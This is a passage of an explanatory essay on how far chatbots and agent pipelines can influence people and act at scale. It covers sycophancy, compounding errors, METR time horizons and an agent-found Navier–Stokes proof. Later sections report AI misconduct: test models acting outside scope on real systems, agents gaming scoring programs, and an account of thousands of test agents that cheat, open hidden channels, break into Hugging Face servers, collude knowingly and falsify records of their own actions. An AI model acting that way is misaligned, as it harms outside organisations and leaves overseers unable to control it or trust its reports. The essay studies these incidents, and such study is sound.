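Similarity between rivals bears on how much power any one company has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how far a company can change people's behaviour through an algorithm. Their main example is a video platform such as YouTube, but the definition fits a chatbot as well:

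P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here *U* is the set of users and |U| is the number of users. For each user *u*, z(u) is some current fact about them, such as how many hours a week they watch a certain kind of video. The company could take any action *f* from a set *F*, such as installing a new ranking system, and z_f(u) is what the same fact would be if it did. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two values are, and E averages over chance. Summing over all users and dividing by |U| gives the average change per person, and "sup" is the largest average change that any action in *F* could produce.

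Suppose a platform with four users has two possible updates. The first would add three hours of viewing for one user and one hour for another, and not affect the other two, for an average change of one hour. The second would add four hours for two users and take four hours away from the other two. Total viewing would stay the same, but the average change, counting increases and decreases alike, would be four hours. The platform's performative power is the larger of these averages, four hours, even if it never makes either update.

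Ordinary experiments can underestimate a company's power to change its users' views. They usually report a net average, in which opposite changes cancel, and they test only one of the many things a company could do. For example, the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot gives a rough lower limit on how far a company could move its users' views on basic income, because a company willing to argue harder might move them further.

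Hardt and colleagues use performative power to distinguish learning people's preferences from steering them. ("Performative" describes predictions that change what they predict.) A video platform can learn what people already like and recommend it. It can also steer them, for instance by rewarding channels for posting very similar videos, which makes their audiences easier to predict and sell to advertisers. The researchers prove that a company with little performative power gains little from steering, so it can do about as well by predicting people as they are.

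In one model of a company's power to steer its users, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Users put up with being steered as long as the service is worth more to them than the trouble. But competition between two companies can reduce that power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes.

Suppose one of two identical chatbots starts to push its users towards expensive insurance. Its users can get the same service from the rival without the pressure, so they all leave, and the company influences nobody. Economists use a similar example of two shops that sell identical goods, where the one that charges a penny more loses every customer.

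This works only if users notice the push, dislike it and can leave freely, and if the rival doesn't have the same fault. If both chatbots push expensive insurance, switching achieves nothing. The sceptic's premise that a rival would have given the same advice describes this second case, in which one company has no effect of its own but the harm remains.

### Do users switch?

Many people seem willing to use a rival to ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

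But a company can lose market share without losing users. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 900 million in February 2026, even as its share fell. New users may have chosen Gemini more often, or people may have used both. To measure switching, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, ideally before and after one chatbot got worse.

Some users do not regard models as interchangeable. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model had lost the personality they were attached to, even though it did better on software engineering tests and made fewer factual errors. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users. If these users resisted switching between two models in the same app, a rival company's model is unlikely to be a perfect substitute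 for them.

Competition between interchangeable chatbots doesn't protect users from a harmful tendency they enjoy, and may even reward it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), a study of personal quarrels, reports that participants trusted a flattering model more than an unflattering one and were more likely to want to use it again. So if two chatbots differed only in how much they flattered people, some users might switch to the more flattering one, even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

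### ChatGPT's flattering update

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed how quickly one change can reach a model's users. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over two days, 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users much more, and OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), though not all of them would have opened it in those few days.

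OpenAI had not intended the flattery. It trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and for this update it had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of the user and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

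OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. None of the tests that a new version had to pass measured flattery. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users already had the old version and that paying users would get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days.

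Having one central model helped spread the problem, but it also helped end it. Retraining half a million human counsellors who had all picked up the same bad habit would have taken years. OpenAI still could not take back advice that people had already followed.

Neither of OpenAI's reports includes measurements of how the update affected people's decisions or wellbeing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's flattery more generally. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern, while about 10% were positive. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, but the user lost that confidence after learning about the flattery. People who post about a chatbot are not typical users, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many of the 500 million were harmed.

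### Grok's unprompted claims

The change three weeks later to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was cruder. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the same day, and the replies largely stopped within hours. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. It promised to publish the prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

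Someone had added an instruction, and every copy that received it behaved differently, even though the weights had not changed. So a company, or one employee with the right access, can give a model a new tendency in minutes without training it.

Grok's public replies usually reach few people. *Asking Grok* (2026), which covers 169,137 pairs of questions and replies on X, reports medians of 44 views, zero likes and zero reposts per reply. At 44 views each, 10,000 replies would get 440,000 views. The actual total could be much higher, since a few very popular replies can raise it without affecting the median. Views also measure only exposure. xAI's explanation included no estimate of how many people read or believed the claims about South Africa.

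In both episodes, people noticed because the behaviour was so strange, such as a reply about South Africa under a post about baseball. A model that recommended one type of pension slightly too often would give each user a reasonable answer, and only someone who compared thousands of answers could find the bias. The speed of these two corrections is therefore good evidence that blatant faults are fixed quickly, but only weak evidence that subtle ones would be.

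### Scaling up one measured effect

The covert chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues is a good basis for a calculation because it took place during fairly ordinary use. Its hidden instruction shifted the vote on basic income by one percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

Suppose 50 million voters use one chatbot, and its owner adds the same kind of instruction:

- best estimate: 50 million × 0.01 = 500,000 votes
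- lower end: 50 million × −0.016 = 800,000 votes in the wrong direction
- upper end: 50 million × 0.037 = 1.85 million votes

Multiplying an estimated effect by a large population makes it look impressive, but also multiplies the uncertainty by the same factor. Adding users does not cancel out that uncertainty, because the same unknown effect applies to the whole group. The data are compatible with both no effect and an effect of more than a million votes.

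The interval also covers only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. The calculation rests on several further assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it could fail | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Users resemble the participants | Researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week | Too high, if ordinary users chat less |
| The subject comes up as often | The researchers added economic news to increase the number of openings | Too high |
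| A campaign can move everyone | The experiment argued against each person's own view, but a real campaign would push one way, and some users would already agree | Too high, perhaps by half if opinion is evenly split |
| The issue is similar | People hold firmer views on well-known candidates and weaker ones on local contests | Either way |
| The effect lasts until the vote | The effect may fade within days or weeks | Too high, if the campaign stops early |
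| Users do not influence one another | People may pass on what they heard, or a journalist may expose the campaign | Either way |
| The company is no more aggressive | It could allow longer or more frequent arguments | Too low |

Most of these corrections make the effect smaller, but the last could make it considerably larger. Nobody has measured enough of them to calculate a better interval.

A bigger experiment would at least reduce the sampling uncertainty. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so narrowing it from about 2.65 points either side to half a point would take about 28 times the original study's 3,160 people, or nearly 90,000. That would be very expensive for a university, but a company with 1.2 billion weekly users could run the test on fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

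## How far a chain of automated steps can carry

Because a pipeline doesn't have to persuade anybody, its effect depends on whether its automated steps all finish and produce what somebody wanted.

### Inside a pipeline

Suppose an online shop uses a pipeline to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a £40 lamp arrived broken.

1. A program copies the email into a template, which tells the model what to do and lists the tools available, such as an order search and a refund command.
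2. The model produces a request to search for the order.
3. The program extracts the request, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
4. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a command to refund £40, which the program sends to the payment company.
5. The payment company's confirmation goes into the text too. The model then produces a reply to the customer, and the program sends it.
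6. The loop stops when the model's output includes an agreed signal that the work is finished, or when the program reaches a limit, such as 20 rounds.

Without the pipeline, a clerk would have read the email and the order, a supervisor might have checked the refund before approving it, and somebody would have reread the reply before sending it. Now nobody reads any of them, and the program only extracts the amount and passes it on. It would also send a refund of £400, unless an engineer had written a rule that refunds above the price of the order go to a person.

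This pipeline is an agent, because the model's outputs determine which step comes next. An engineer can also set the steps in advance. For a bigger job, one copy of the model may divide the work into parts, other copies do the parts, and another combines the results. In each arrangement, later steps usually use the results of earlier ones without checking them.

People often still read the beginning and end of an automated chain. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. They can judge a result without having read the hundreds of outputs that led to it.

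### The argument that errors compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the best-known argument that such chains cannot run very far. In a post reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

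If each step of a pipeline succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing repairs a mistake, the probability that all n steps succeed is p^n.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. A sceptic could conclude that any chain long enough to do something important will fail before it finishes.

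But errors compound only across steps that depend on one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task. If the shop's pipeline takes six steps per complaint and handles 100,000 complaints a month, it runs 100,000 short chains. With 99% accuracy at each step, it would handle about 94,000 complaints correctly and get about 6,000 wrong. So a model can have a large effect through short chains alone, if there are enough of them.

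The argument also depends on errors being both independent and impossible to recover from. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that these assumptions hold in real systems, especially where something checks the outputs. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

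### Small improvements and much longer chains

Even if both assumptions hold, the formula does not imply that chains must stay short. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for H, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With s at 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases H from 69 steps to 693, which makes the feasible chain in a pipeline ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would be less than one percentage point and might look like slowing progress.

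Sinha and colleagues then tested how models do on long chains. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the facts, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without reasoning first, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, a model would get through 69 turns without a mistake about half the time, so the models' error rates must have risen as the task went on.

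To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier total correct, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone causes some errors. The more wrong totals they inserted, the further accuracy fell, including in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest the reason is that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

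In tests of long chains of steps, an early error made some models more likely to make others, but this did not happen with "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Thinking models also completed far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without reasoning, while R1, the thinking version, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures no longer describe the best that models can do. But the results show that when one error leads to others, a real chain can succeed less often than p^n, the rate expected if each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p. They also show that a change in how a model runs can remove this problem.

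### Checks and votes

Checking each step can make longer chains practical without a better model. Suppose each step goes wrong 1% of the time, but a check catches nine in ten of those errors and the program repeats the failed steps. About 0.1% of steps still end in an error, so the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. In software work, the check is often a test that runs the new code. If the test fails, the program adds the error message to the model's next prompt.

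When no test exists, the program can run the same step three times and take the majority answer. With a 1% error rate and independent attempts, the majority is wrong only if two or three attempts are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

(1 − 0.0003)^100 ≈ 97%

Taking the majority answer from three attempts at each step raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 97%. This assumes that wrong attempts always agree with each other. If they disagree, no answer has a majority and the program can try again, which raises the chance further.

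Voting among copies of one model helps less than this, because the copies share the same weights and often fail on the same cases. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from steps that every copy gets wrong, perhaps because the instruction is misleading, and the other half comes from independent slips. Voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the shared errors, so the error rate falls only to about 0.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 60% instead of 97%. Adding a thousand more copies would raise that chance by less than one percentage point. Votes from rival models would help more, though their errors overlap too.

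METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was therefore near 50%, but majority voting could hardly have raised it above two-thirds, because extra copies would have kept failing on the hardest third. Sinha and colleagues found that combining the outputs of parallel runs did not help as much as using a larger model.

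### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can work very well when the steps are small and clear. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more.

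Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate copy of the model, which received only the information it needed for that move. For every move, their program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. It also discarded replies with formatting errors, because a reply with the wrong format may also contain the wrong move. They intended this filter to remove errors that several copies might share. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake, using relatively small models that did not reason before answering.

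The arithmetic explains why this is possible. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

At p = 99%, the chance of completing the whole puzzle without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one wrong move in a million and raises that chance to 34%. A lead of four reduces errors to one wrong move in 96 million and raises the chance to about 99%, and each move takes only about four votes.

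By the same formula, if only 40% of votes are right, requiring a lead of four reduces the chance of choosing the right answer to 16%, because voting favors whichever answer is more common. The method therefore needs steps small enough that the right answer is also the most likely one. Meyerson and colleagues assume those steps are already defined and leave open how a system could find them on its own. Every step in the Towers of Hanoi is a legal move of one disk, but a shop that wants a pipeline to settle a dispute with a supplier has no comparable set of defined steps.

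### How long a task can a model finish?

METR tests models on whole tasks, without dividing them into steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. It therefore measures a model by its *50% time horizon*, or how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

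METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, with tools and a limit on tokens and time, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people take. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

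The horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

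The trend is better established than any single model's time horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few of the tasks were that long. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

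Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

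A 50% success rate is usually far too low for a pipeline that nobody supervises. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates that public models in early 2026 could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50% success, but only tasks an hour and a half long with 80% success. If every task carried the same constant risk of failure per hour, the 80% figure would be nearly four hours, about a third of the 50% figure. The gap may be wider because tasks of the same length differ so much that the model fails some every time and others hardly ever.

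Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Tests and real work

METR's main collection consists mostly of software tasks that are self-contained, clearly described and can be scored automatically. Most jobs that take people months require working with others, and much of the work cannot be scored automatically. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than experienced staff. So a one-week horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for a week.

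Horizons estimated from companies' own records are shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons for the work their staff actually give to AI. At 80% success, these were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal's summary. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

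Part of this gap could come from impossible requests. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But difficulty also varies by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

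Work that requires judgement is harder still. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

These findings are compatible with METR's trend. Long chains work best where a program can check the result, because the check used in testing can also catch errors during the work. They are much less reliable where only a person can judge the result.

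### Completing the wrong task

When a chain fails visibly, it stops with an error message, runs out of time or produces code that does not pass its tests. Often the main harm is a delay, and somebody knows the work is not done. A chain that stops halfway can still do damage, for instance after paying half the suppliers, but people know where to start looking.

A chain can also run to the end and complete the wrong task. Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent to reduce open complaints to zero by Friday, and the agent closes them all without answering any. Every step succeeds, and the manager's screen shows zero. The manager finds out only when customers write again or shop elsewhere.

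The compounding-error argument covers only mistakes made while carrying out a plan, not mistakes in the plan itself. Voting won't help if most copies misread the instruction in the same way. Greater reliability can even make the harm worse. If a misguided plan takes 100 steps, an agent with 99% success per step will complete it 37% of the time, while one with 99.9% will complete it 90% of the time.

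Some runs pass a test without doing what it was meant to measure. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers examined runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% illegitimate. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) describes a milder problem in a test built from real software projects. Human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automated tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions, though many of the rejected changes may have worked.

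Repeating failed runs can make hidden failures more common. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, half the runs pass an automatic check, and 16% of those passes are illegitimate. The company has 500 visible failures and 80 hidden ones. If it repeats the failed runs until they all pass, and the same share of passes is illegitimate, it ends up with 160 hidden failures and records that show every task succeeded.

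Hidden failures can do more harm than visible ones because the next step in the pipeline acts on them. If a refund fails to go through, no money is sent until somebody fixes it, but if a refund goes to the wrong customer, the money is sent and the next program records it as settled. METR finds illegitimate successes by searching its runs with language models and keywords, then having several people review the flagged runs. A company that wanted the same protection would have to pay people to read some of its pipeline's outputs, even though the pipeline was built so that they wouldn't have to.

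## What many copies acting through tools have done

A person who reads advice to contact the police can ignore it. But when an agent produces a command to submit a form on a police website, the software around it submits the form, and the website stores whatever it receives. An agent can act only within its *permissions*, meaning the accounts, network connections and commands it can actually use. Uptake, in the formula for an effect, is close to one for any action the permissions allow and zero for any action the software actually blocks.

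This applies only to an agent's first effects. Later effects may depend on people again. For example, a detective has to read and believe a tip before it can lead to anyone's imprisonment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, the same commands could have reached only the simulation. The institute has since changed its practice.

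An agent can also have permissions that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models being tested got into real systems belonging to other organisations. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet.

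### How many copies can run at once

The number of copies that can run at the same time depends on how fast the available chips can produce tokens and how fast each copy has to run:

copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each copy

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the total for the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power. Epoch AI supposed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. It worked out how long the chips would need to do the calculations and move the data, then corrected the result using 111 real test runs. It took 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users would accept. Dividing by that speed gives the last column of this table:

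| Text the model reads before writing 1,000 tokens | Total output per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | about 14 million |

Agents belong nearer the bottom of the table than ordinary chats, because an agent's text includes a growing record of its commands and their results.

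No company has all these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that about half its computing power that year went to running models for users. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), supplies the rest of the calculation. It assumes that 480,000 such chips can perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, and that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Putting the two together:

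- chips running models: 1.74 million ÷ 2 = 870,000
- operations per day: (870,000 ÷ 480,000) × 10²⁵ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵
- tokens per second: about 350 million to 2.1 billion
- copies at 35 tokens per second: about 10 million to 60 million

This leaves out the computation needed for reading. An agent often reads many tokens for each one it writes, so the number of agents could be more than ten times lower. But these figures are a year old, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models more than triples each year. One large company can probably run between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of copies.

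One copy may do more or less work than one person. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate also compared OpenAI's daily output of about 19 trillion tokens with human labor. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, that output could replace the work of 80 million people on tasks the model could do. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the output could replace the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI settled on about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

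People were making such estimates before the chips existed. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who spoke of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after AI reached human level. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. These numbers no longer look far-fetched, but it is harder to say what so many copies can do together.

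### A proof by 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a system of AI agents had proved that the speed can become infinite. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit.

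The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 41 tokens per second for each agent. By the estimate above, the group's output was about a thousandth or less of what OpenAI's chips for running models could produce, though the unreleased model behind the agents may need more computation per token than GPT-5.

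Many organisations could also afford the cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million of that.

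People chose the problems, wrote the prompts and assigned the agents. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also assigned agents to easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and later passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

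At least three sets of weights took part in the proof, so it was not strictly the work of one model. OpenAI was still training the internal model and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Having so many copies helps most when one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

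1 − (1 − p)^N

If each copy has a one in 5,000 chance of finding a correct proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% with 100 copies and about 86% with 10,000. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because a program can pick out the one correct proof among thousands of failures. A shop that uses 10,000 copies to handle complaints gets no such advantage, because it needs nearly every copy to be right.

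The formula fails if all the copies try the same thing and get stuck in the same place. OpenAI reduced that risk by encouraging groups to try different approaches. The agents also built on one another's results, which they could not have done working independently.

### Who would have proved it anyway?

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputed OpenAI's account of how it found the proof. He had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI before they could publish, and that OpenAI's researchers then used the company's model to finish the proof.

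OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. But it says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that the two were first to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and notes that its own Euler result needs no such force.

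The dispute matters for judging how much difference OpenAI's agents made, as well as who deserves credit. Scientific American also reports Buckmaster's statement that the pair had made significant progress on the problem in August. If they would soon have finished without OpenAI, the agents brought the answer forward by only a short time, even though the problem had been open for 90 years. If they would have got stuck, the agents may have saved mathematicians years of work. Neither side's account shows which would have happened.

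### Half a million lines of code

Copies of a model can also do a large amount of routine work. Suppose one engineer supervises agents that take ten days to rewrite a company's 500,000-line program in another programming language.

That is 50,000 lines a day. Someone reading one line a second would need almost 14 hours to read a day's output, so the engineer could not check it all by reading. A rewrite is easier to check automatically than most projects, because the old program shows what the new one should do. People have also made the hard decisions about what the program is for and how it should behave.

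Translating so much code by hand could take a team many months, so without AI the company might have left the program as it was. But if the new version did the same things as the old one, the immediate effect on users would be modest, and the half a million lines of code could matter less to the world than a single proof or one wrong command.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a set of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand full transcripts.

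OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. In the process, they found a way to exchange messages. Over 50 agents were using it within hours, and about 1,200 by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Much of this traffic concerned one project, fooling the program that scored the tests. Agents searched Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, for clues to how the scoring worked. On the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, less than three days after the first message, they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems. About 700 agents took part.

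The agents coordinated, though they also duplicated work and came into conflict. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to that coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tests so that the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached.

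More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the others. Their errors were correlated, in that copies with the same weights, in the same situation, mostly chose the same action. Among 533 people from different backgrounds, we would expect more to refuse, and perhaps somebody to raise the alarm.

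But these copies included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, so the damage cannot be attributed to a single model.

The known damage was serious but limited. Outsiders' software had run on the servers of a company that many AI developers rely on, and the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. Yet they found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scoring program. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such records to find out what happened.

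*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a calmer assessment from Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson pointed out that the agents were still trying to complete a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Both points are correct. Shutting agents down limits how long an incident lasts, but it doesn't undo what hundreds of them have already done in an afternoon.

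### One false tip in Philadelphia

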